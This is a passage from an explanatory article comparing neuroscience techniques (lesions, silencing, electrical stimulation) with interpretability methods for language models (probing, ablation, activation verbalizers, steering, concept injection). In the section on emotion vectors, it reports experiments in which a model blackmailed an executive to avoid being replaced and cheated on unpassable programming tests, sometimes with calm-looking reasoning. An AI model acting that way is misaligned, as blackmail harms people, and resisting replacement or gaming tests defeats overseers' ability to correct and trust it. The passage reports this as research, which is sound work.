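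Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave BERT the erased labels back as extra input and retrained its final step. This should restore its accuracy if the erasure removed only the intended information. Accuracy returned to about 97 per cent after the careful methods but only 87 per cent after the old one.

They had no data for retesting the phrase boundaries. That result probably holds, since a method that removes too much should exaggerate the damage, and they found none. But all of these methods erase only what a linear classifier can find, so a network might still recover the information nonlinearly.

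Hu and colleagues present the findings from brains and language models as evidence of the same gap between information that is present and information that is used. The evidence for use is stronger in language models, where researchers can subtract a single direction from the activity. Neuroscientists can't do this in a living brain, because silencing a group of cells removes all the information they carry. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, researchers can also insert the information that a probe has identified into a model and test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, or push activations along the probe's direction.

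### Keeping the probe from doing the work

A probe can also succeed because of what it learns itself. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can beat guessing even on random labels. It can do this by memorizing which label goes with each word. To check for this, they proposed a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is 97 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 93 per cent accurate on the random labels. Most of its success could then come from memorization. If it scored only 60 per cent on the random labels, the result for parts of speech would be stronger evidence about the network. Ravichander and colleagues guarded against memorization by testing their probe on words absent from its training data.

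Researchers also limit the probe's power, usually by keeping it linear. A small neural network could solve the monkey's button problem from the animal and the task alone, which a linear classifier can't. With such a network as the probe, cells that carry only those two facts would seem to carry the right response too, when the probe had computed it. A powerful enough probe could decode the names of objects from the retina. Probes can even succeed on networks with random weights.

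The limit has a cost, since a linear probe will miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form and does use.

### From brain scans to sentences

The decoder's own contribution to the output is the biggest problem when the output is text. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin decoded text from functional MRI. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers trained a model for each person to predict the brain's response to any text. To decode a new story, the software used a language model to propose possible next words, and at each step kept the versions whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

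The decoded stories often captured the gist in different words. When the speaker in a story didn't have a driver's licence yet, the decoder wrote that she had not even started to learn to drive. The blood-oxygen signal rises and falls over about ten seconds, in which a speaker can say twenty words or more, so the scan can't determine each word. The language model supplies the grammar and most of the detail. The researchers compared the decoded stories with text that the language model wrote without any brain data, to find out how much the scans added.

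In November 2025, Tomoyasu Horikawa published a method that uses brain scans to describe videos people are watching or remembering. Linear decoders first use the scan to estimate the features a language model would compute for a caption of the video. A second language model then revises a phrase word by word until the phrase's features match the estimate. For videos that people were watching, the descriptions could be used to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time.

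### From activations to sentences

AI researchers can give a language model the activations themselves. *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, describes a model that answers questions about activations, which the researchers insert into its prompt in place of certain tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, let the model describe an activation without a question. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short passages of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The researchers train the two together and score them by

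variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation).

Training both copies on summaries of text written by Claude gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned Russian well before the reply began and, in a prompt that mentioned vodka, even before that word appeared. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

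The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

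The verbalizer may also add information of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on earlier methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* One common benchmark uses questions about facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country. A verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations in a Llama model was right 64 per cent of the time. The same kind of model did equally well when given the original text instead of activations, so the benchmark can't show whether a verbalizer reveals anything about the model's internal state.

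In another experiment, the researchers taught the verbalizer facts about invented people. The target model had never encountered these people, so a faithful description of its activations could not contain the facts. Yet the verbalizer gave the taught answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses explain some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

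Better reconstruction has not reduced false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that it rose in three open models as reconstruction improved. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for dogs and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap, the score could still be perfect while the text misled readers.

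Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from the descriptions. The test used 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The model Qwen2.5-7B processed each conversation, and a verbalizer described one of the model's activations. Software also wrote short true statements about each conversation, along with false versions that changed one or two details. Another language model had to pick out the true statement. Its score was the share of false versions that it ranked below the true one, with ties counted as half. Some false versions are easy to spot without evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations and calculated

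gain = (score − score with wrong descriptions) / (1 − score with wrong descriptions).

The score was 0.615 with the right descriptions and 0.563 with the wrong ones, a gain of 12 per cent. A language model that read the conversation itself gained almost 100 per cent. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for working out what was said in it.

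A reader can check facts about a conversation by reading it, so the descriptions would be more valuable for facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï tested this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could decode the hint's influence from the activation, but the written descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since built versions that use activations from several layers and tokens. Their descriptions contain fewer false claims, and they do better on a set of tests that includes spotting when a hint has misled a model, though long training can worsen the results on some of the tests.

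## Removing parts: lesions, silencing and ablation

Besides erasing one kind of information, researchers can disable a whole part of a network and see what the animal, patient or model can no longer do. A lesion is lasting damage to part of a brain, while silencing temporarily stops that part's activity with a drug, cooling or light. Interpretability researchers call their version ablation, an old word for cutting away tissue.

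Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, borrowed the method openly from neuroscience. They trained a network from scratch five times to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They divided the neurons of one layer into ten groups and switched off one group at a time by setting its weights to zero. Only a few groups made much difference. Removing one of these pushed the steering in a consistent direction, but no single removal completely destroyed the network's ability to make a movement.

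Removing a part tests whether a behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour stops and nothing else has changed, the part was necessary, but this doesn't show what the part does. For example, people who lose their sight can no longer read print, but this doesn't mean their eyes stored the rules of grammar. Researchers faced the same problem when they removed single transistors from a microprocessor.

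### Double dissociation

Suppose that damage to area A impairs task 1 but not task 2. Area A may do something that only task 1 needs, or task 1 may simply be harder. For example, both tasks might draw on the same supply of attention. If a healthy brain has 100 points of attention, task 1 needs 80 and task 2 needs 40, then any damage that cuts the supply to 60 will impair task 1 but not task 2, wherever the damage is.

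When damage to area A spoils task 1 but not task 2, neuroscientists look for a second case in which damage to area B spoils task 2 but not task 1. They do this because a loss of attention could not spoil task 2 alone. The two cases together are called a double dissociation.

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. Molaison could still repeat a string of digits about as well as other people, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. Around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., with damage elsewhere in the brain, who struggled to repeat more than one or two digits but could learn new things normally. A single memory system, weaker in one patient than in the other, could not explain both cases.

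Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each task has its own part. In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial network that had learned to read words. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, and severe damage to another set mostly impaired its reading of concrete words, but the network used both sets for both kinds of word.

### Finding language areas in brains and models

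Language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists locate them separately in each person with a test called a localizer. In the localizer that Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in 2010, a person in a scanner reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language areas.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, taken from the human procedure. The units they measured were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 of them. For each unit, they calculated

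t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation strengths for sentences and made-up words, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. A high t means that the unit responds more strongly to sentences, by a margin that is large compared with its variation.

The researchers then ablated the units with the highest t-values in ten of the models, none with more than 13 billion parameters. As a control, they ablated three random sets of the same number of units in each model, one set at a time, drawn from the remaining units. The table gives the ten models' average scores on three language tests.

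| Share of units removed | Language units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

In one of the tests, the model chooses the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50 per cent. After losing 1 per cent of their units, four of the ten models scored within four points of chance. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so after losing a random 1 per cent of its units, but without its language units it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

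The effect varied a lot between models. Removing 0.125 per cent of the units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by less than 2. Gemma-2B also lost 9 points when the researchers removed 1 per cent of its units at random, so some of the damage in that model came from the number of units removed, regardless of which ones.

The localizer thus transferred well as a way to find units that matter for language. But removing those units did not produce the dissociation that neuroscientists see in patients. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at every task given as text.

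The choice of units may also have contributed. Removing a number from the residual stream deletes whatever earlier layers had stored there, which is more like cutting a connection between components than removing a component.

### Looking for separate kinds of reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for other brain networks. One compares hard sums with easy ones to find the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult thinking. The other finds areas for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It compares ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. They found signs of units specialized for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four.

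Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested these two localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They set 1 per cent of the units to zero and added a second control, the units that the localizer ranked lowest. Removing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than removing the controls. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. Units from the arithmetic localizer mattered more for theory of mind than units from the theory-of-mind localizer. A random control alone can fail to reveal this problem, because it matches the number of units but not other properties that make a unit important.

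Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how active they were. They used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". They scored each neuron by

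(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to the neuron.

A neuron gets a high score only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and can influence the answer. Processing common to both prompts, such as recognizing the word "table", tends to cancel out.

The researchers did this for 46 tasks of four kinds in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons and changed their activations while the model did a different task. They gave the neurons the activations they would have had on the other prompt in the pair, rather than switching them off. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

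| Neurons selected for | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Interfering with neurons selected for the other three kinds of task lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Language and reasoning therefore show a double dissociation in these models. Interfering with language neurons mostly produced grammatical errors and left the reasoning intact, while interfering with physical-reasoning neurons produced wrong conclusions in good English. The evidence for separate social-reasoning neurons is weaker because the difference measured for them could be due to chance.

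Han and colleagues argue that the models share the brain's division of labour. This claim about mechanism depends partly on how they grouped the tasks, many of which nobody has tested in a brain scanner. Arithmetic tasks also have numerical answers in common, so some of the formal-reasoning neurons may help to write numbers rather than to calculate.

A finer search can also show where functions share units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a localizer for 67 features of English grammar in seven models. They found that different types of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, relied on the same units.

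### When silencing does more harm than a lesion

Removing a part can also stop a behaviour by disturbing other parts. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this in zebra finches. A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and repeats it with little change. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing, and a smaller area called Nif sends HVC excitatory signals.

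The researchers silenced Nif in five birds by injecting a drug on both sides of the brain. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their usual structure and resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC did not explain the change. This experiment alone would suggest that Nif is essential for singing.

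But after the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds did not sing for two days, and their songs were close to normal as soon as they resumed. They therefore had not relearned the song by practising.

To find out what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped sharply at once in the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of Nif. The birds sang again after about an hour, and some of these first songs were badly degraded. HVC's resting activity recovered over the following hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during the song was back to normal by the third.

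Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of neurons in which each one triggers the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron needs an input of 10 to fire, and gets 8 from the previous neuron and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8, so the chain stops and the song breaks off. Real neurons become more sensitive when their activity stays too low. Once the threshold has gradually fallen to 7, an input of 8 is enough, and the chain runs again without Nif.

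The same thing happened in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined their timing, although rats with much larger lesions there had performed well when tested 5 to 10 days after surgery. One rat that went through both procedures showed the same difference.

Otchy and colleagues call a part "permissive" if a behaviour needs it to be active at the time but doesn't need any information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Nif is permissive for an adult's song but may still be instructive for learning one.

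The disturbance probably depends on how long and how completely researchers silence the area. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, a study of the same song circuit, used 200-millisecond flashes of light to disturb the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC. The songs of four birds did not measurably change.

### Self-repair in language models

Ablation in a language model can also make a part look less important than it was. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual sentences, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the score of the model's preferred next word. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that score through the residual stream. The total effect is how much the score falls when researchers ablate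 the layer and let all later layers respond.

The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. But for most layers and prompts it was smaller. The difference measures how much later layers compensated:

compensation = direct effect − total effect.

If a layer adds 3 to a word's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 1, later layers have made up 2. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and those in layer 20 then raised the preferred word's score more than before. Some feed-forward layers that usually lower that score also lowered it less. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. On average, the model made up only part of the loss.

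Kevin Wang and colleagues had seen an extreme case in 2022, in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they removed the three heads that contributed most to copying the right name into the answer, the model's preference for that name over the wrong one fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of models processing ordinary text. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, though in some cases it more than made up for the loss. Part of it occurred without any later component taking over. A model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before computing its final scores, so removing one contribution can make the others count for more.

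For example, suppose the stream is (16, 12) and a word's score is the first number divided by the stream's length. The length is 20, so the score is 16/20 = 0.8. One head contributed (7, 0), so its direct effect is 7/20 = 0.35. Without that head, the stream is (9, 12), its length is 15 and the score is 9/15 = 0.6. The score falls by 0.2 instead of 0.35 because the stream is shorter, even though every other component's output is unchanged. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could offset as much as 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

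Hu and colleagues present self-repair and the songbird study as two cases of the same difficulty, which is that the effect of a removal depends partly on how the rest of the system responds. In the birds, the remaining neurons changed over hours and days, but a language model's parameters stay fixed, so its later layers apply the same arithmetic to a different input. The model's compensation is complete by the end of the run and is the same every time a researcher repeats the experiment.

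Waiting after a lesion helps with birds but not with models. After two days, a researcher can see which effects on a bird were only temporary, although over longer periods other parts of the brain may take on new functions. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs took 30 to 90 days to recover, and some of HVC's activity was still abnormal afterwards. The nearest equivalent in an AI model would be to train it further after the ablation.

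### Two parts that can each do the job

Removing a part is most misleading when either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone. If parts A and B each count as 1 when intact and 0 when removed, this redundant system produces the behaviour when A + B is at least 1, while a system that needs both parts produces it only when A + B is 2.

| Removed | Redundant system | System that needs both |
|---|---|---|
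| Nothing | Works | Works |
| A | Works | Fails |
| B | Works | Fails |
| A and B | Fails | Fails |

A researcher who removed one part at a time from the redundant system would conclude that neither part matters. The double removal reveals the mistake. If an effect of 1 means that the behaviour stops and 0 means that it continues, researchers can calculate

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing A + effect of removing B).

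This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the redundant system and 1 − 2 = −1 for the one that needs both. A result of 0 would mean the effects add up. The test is easy for two known parts, but a language model can have hundreds of thousands of pairs of attention heads, and the number of larger groups grows much faster.

*Methods matter*, a review of lesion and silencing techniques, describes redundancy in the control of rapid eye movements. Two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. Permanent loss of one area causes an animal only temporary difficulties, but loss of both causes lasting ones.

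In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues used silencing to find a similar arrangement in mice. A mouse had to feel an object with its whiskers, wait, and then lick to the left or right. During the wait, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the coming lick. The researchers wanted to know how the brain maintained this plan. Hu and colleagues describe three possibilities, which predict different results:

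| How the brain maintains the plan | One side briefly silenced | Both sides briefly silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each side needs the other | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side recovers |
| Each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |

When Nuo Li and colleagues silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the end of the wait. These results match the third possibility. They also cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain and found that each side could still maintain the plan by itself.

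The effect of silencing also depends on when it ends. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* describes an earlier experiment in which silencing one side during the wait biased mice towards licking on that side. If the silencing lasts until the mouse has to move, the other side has no time to restore the plan.

The mouse result resembles self-repair in a language model more than the songbirds' recovery does, because it took well under a day and needed no relearning. But the mouse's silenced area came back into use with help from its partner, whereas an ablated head stays ablated for the whole run and only later components can compensate.

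### Zero, average or resampled

An AI researcher who removes a component has to replace its output with some number, because the rest of the model takes that output as input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 after a plural subject and 9 after a singular one, and the two kinds of subject are equally common. A later part subtracts 10, then makes "are" more likely if the result is positive and "is" more likely if it is negative. The prompt is "The keys on the table", so the right answer is "are".

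| Method | New activation | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 11 | 1 | Favours "are" |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 | Strongly favours "is" |
| Average ablation | 10 | 0 | No preference |
| Resampled ablation, using a random prompt | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 | Favours either, at random |
| Counterfactual ablation, using the opposite prompt | 9 | −1 | Favours "is" |

Zero ablation removes the information about number, but it also pushes the later part far outside its normal range. Average ablation removes the information without favouring an answer. It can still produce a value that never normally occurs, as it does here. Resampling always uses realistic values, but the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found the effect varied substantially between replacements.

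Han and colleagues used the counterfactual method for their main results, so they both removed the correct information and gave the model misleading information. They compared three methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks of the same kind.

| Neurons selected for | Counterfactual | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
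| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

In every row, the counterfactual method did more than twice as much damage as average or zero ablation. With those two methods, accuracy on tasks of other kinds fell by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the dissociation remains. But the model still performed fairly well without these neurons, and a reader who took the counterfactual figures as the effect of losing them would greatly overestimate that effect.

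Zero ablation is closest to silencing or to the first hours after a lesion. Like a dead neuron, a zeroed component sends no signal. Many artificial neurons are often at zero anyway, just as many biological neurons are often silent. But if a component's output normally stays around some other value, setting it to zero removes a steady input that later parts rely on, much as happened to HVC when it suddenly lost its input from Nif.

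Average ablation is closer to the birds' condition a few days later, when HVC was back to its usual level of activity but no longer received Nif's signals. The resemblance is loose, because HVC's own neurons had adjusted, while in the model the researcher replaces the missing input. Resampled and counterfactual ablation don't resemble a lesion, since damaged tissue can't send the signals it would have sent in response to a different stimulus.

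## Adding or swapping activity: stimulation, steering and patching

Removing a part can show that a behaviour depends on it. Researchers can also add or replace activity and see whether the behaviour changes in the direction they predicted. In a brain, they stimulate neurons with electric current or light. In an AI model, they add a vector to the activations (steering) or replace activations with those from another run (activation patching).

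### Stimulating face cells in monkeys

In electrical stimulation, an experimenter sends brief pulses of current through a thin electrode. The current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells and fibres, and many of them fire, whatever their type. Optogenetics is more selective. The experimenter gives chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel, usually with a harmless virus. Light then opens the channel and lets positive ions flow in, so only those neurons respond directly.

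*Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (Afraz, Kiani and Esteky, 2006) used electrical current to test whether neurons that respond to faces affect what a monkey judges to be a face. These neurons lie in the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the ventral stream. Two monkeys learned to look at a picture for 54 milliseconds and then move their eyes to one of two targets, one for "face" and one for "not a face". The pictures ranged from clear to pure noise, and correct answers earned juice.

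At each site, the researchers first measured how well the neurons near the electrode distinguished faces from other things:

d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average responses to faces and to other images, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. They called a site face-selective if d′ was above 1. They then stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 others while the monkeys did the task, using ten pulses in 50 milliseconds.

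Stimulation made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, but at only one of the other 55. That site's d′ of 0.94 was just below the cut-off. Stimulation did not shift choices the other way at any site. The effect was larger where the surrounding tissue was also face-selective, as expected if the current spreads.

The timing of the current also mattered. When it arrived 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture, which is when these neurons normally start to respond, sites with a higher d′ had larger effects (correlation 0.64). When it arrived in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals reach the area, d′ and effect size were not significantly correlated. If the current had simply pushed the eyes towards one target, its timing should have made little difference.

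To measure the size of the effect, Afraz and colleagues fitted the monkeys' choices with the formula

probability of choosing "face" = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + λ)).

x is the percentage of visual signal in the picture, positive for faces and negative for other things. The constant a is the monkey's general preference for one answer, b is its sensitivity to the picture, and λ is the effect of the stimulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 0, b = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. When the picture is pure noise (x = 0), stimulation raises the probability of "face" from 50 to 62 per cent. Since 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, the stimulation has the same effect as adding 10 percentage points of face signal to the picture.

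*Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review, describes similar results for other judgements. For example, stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion makes monkeys more likely to report motion in that direction. But the cells' preference doesn't always predict the result. *It is not just the category* (Kumar, Mergan and Vogels, 2022) found that the effects of stimulation in monkeys depended on several factors besides the category the site preferred.

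Stimulation changes activity far from the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports on a patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any of four regions reduced face-selective activity in distant ones, some of them on the other side of the brain. A change in behaviour caused by stimulation may therefore depend on activity in regions far from the electrode.

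### How steering works

To steer a language model, researchers add a vector to the residual stream at one or more layers while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector.

Researchers often get the vector by subtracting activations recorded without a concept from activations recorded with it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. This removes what the prompts share.

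Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers. The prompt about bread gives (4, 1, 3) and the average for other words is (1, 1, −1), so the vector for bread is the difference, (3, 0, 4). On an unrelated prompt, the model's activation is (2, 3, 6). Steering with a strength of 0.5 adds (1.5, 0, 2), which gives (3.5, 3, 8).

If the model scores the token "bread" with the weights (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), and nothing in between changes, its score rises from 2.5 to 3.4. After the softmax function, this increase of 0.9 makes "bread" e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as likely relative to any token whose score stays the same. A negative strength would make it less likely. λ works the same way in the formula for the monkeys' choices. A value of 0.5 multiplies the odds of choosing "face" by about 1.6, whatever the picture.

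Steering is more precise than electrical stimulation. A steering vector specifies a separate change to each activation it is added to, raising some and lowering others, while an electrode's current mostly drives whichever cells are close. But the vector is only as specific as the comparison used to produce it. If most of the texts about desperation also mention deadlines, the "desperation" vector will partly be a vector for deadlines.

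Researchers can also steer with a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, as Anthropic did in May 2024 to make Golden Gate Claude. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This showed that one direction can change behaviour, but a feature held at that strength may have effects that it never has in ordinary use.

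### Steering with emotion concepts

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarizes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then ran the stories back through the model and computed a vector for each emotion from the activations.

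To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user said they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The steering experiments tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. In one scenario, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

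Some of the other effects would have been hard to guess. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but adding a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" vector made the model more likely to cheat, and the "calm" vector made it less likely. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and composed, so the text alone would have shown no sign of the internal change.

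The blackmail results come from an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way. The experiments show that certain vectors influence the model's behaviour, but Anthropic stresses that they don't show whether the model feels anything. The vectors' names come from the stories. The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" support these names, but the "desperate" vector might also represent urgency or high stakes.

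*How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from the Luo neuroscience lab at Stanford, says it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us anything about those in brains. It suggests there is more to learn from the process of analysing a system whose parts are all visible.

### What patients say they see

The monkeys in Afraz and colleagues' experiment could answer only "face" or "not a face", so it is unclear whether the current made them see a face or only made them more inclined to give that answer. Human patients can describe what they experience. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective cortex in a patient who was looking at Parvizi. The patient said that Parvizi had turned into somebody else and that his nose was sagging.

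Patients who expect an effect may report one even when there is none, so researchers check for false alarms with sham trials, which follow the same procedure without any current. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes tests at 52 sites in the fusiform area, on the underside of the brain, of which 24 were face-selective. Patients looked at a face and said whether it changed. They reported distortions only during real stimulation, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because clinical time and equipment did not allow stricter tests.

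In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, a study of two regions on the inner surface of the brain, patients also rarely reported changes on sham trials. The reports are less reliable in other ways. According to *Evoking artificial speech perception through invasive brain stimulation for brain-computer interfaces*, identical stimulation can produce different perceptions in different patients, or in the same patient at different times. Researchers also can't check whether a patient's description is correct, because nobody knows in advance what a given current should make the patient perceive.

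In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to report whether a pulse of light had stimulated their inferior temporal cortex. The researchers then used machine learning to alter pictures until the monkeys found it hard to tell an altered picture from real stimulation. These pictures give some idea of what the stimulation looked like to the monkeys.

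### Asking a model about an injected concept

Lindsey gave Claude models a test much like the monkeys'. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and that some trials would be controls, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector for one of 50 words from just before the question until the end of the answer, so here the researcher does know the right answer.

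At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Lindsey counted only answers in which the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Injections also did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

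Other groups have repeated the test on models with open weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest such models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that also process images and showed them a plain grey picture during the basic version of the test.

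| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
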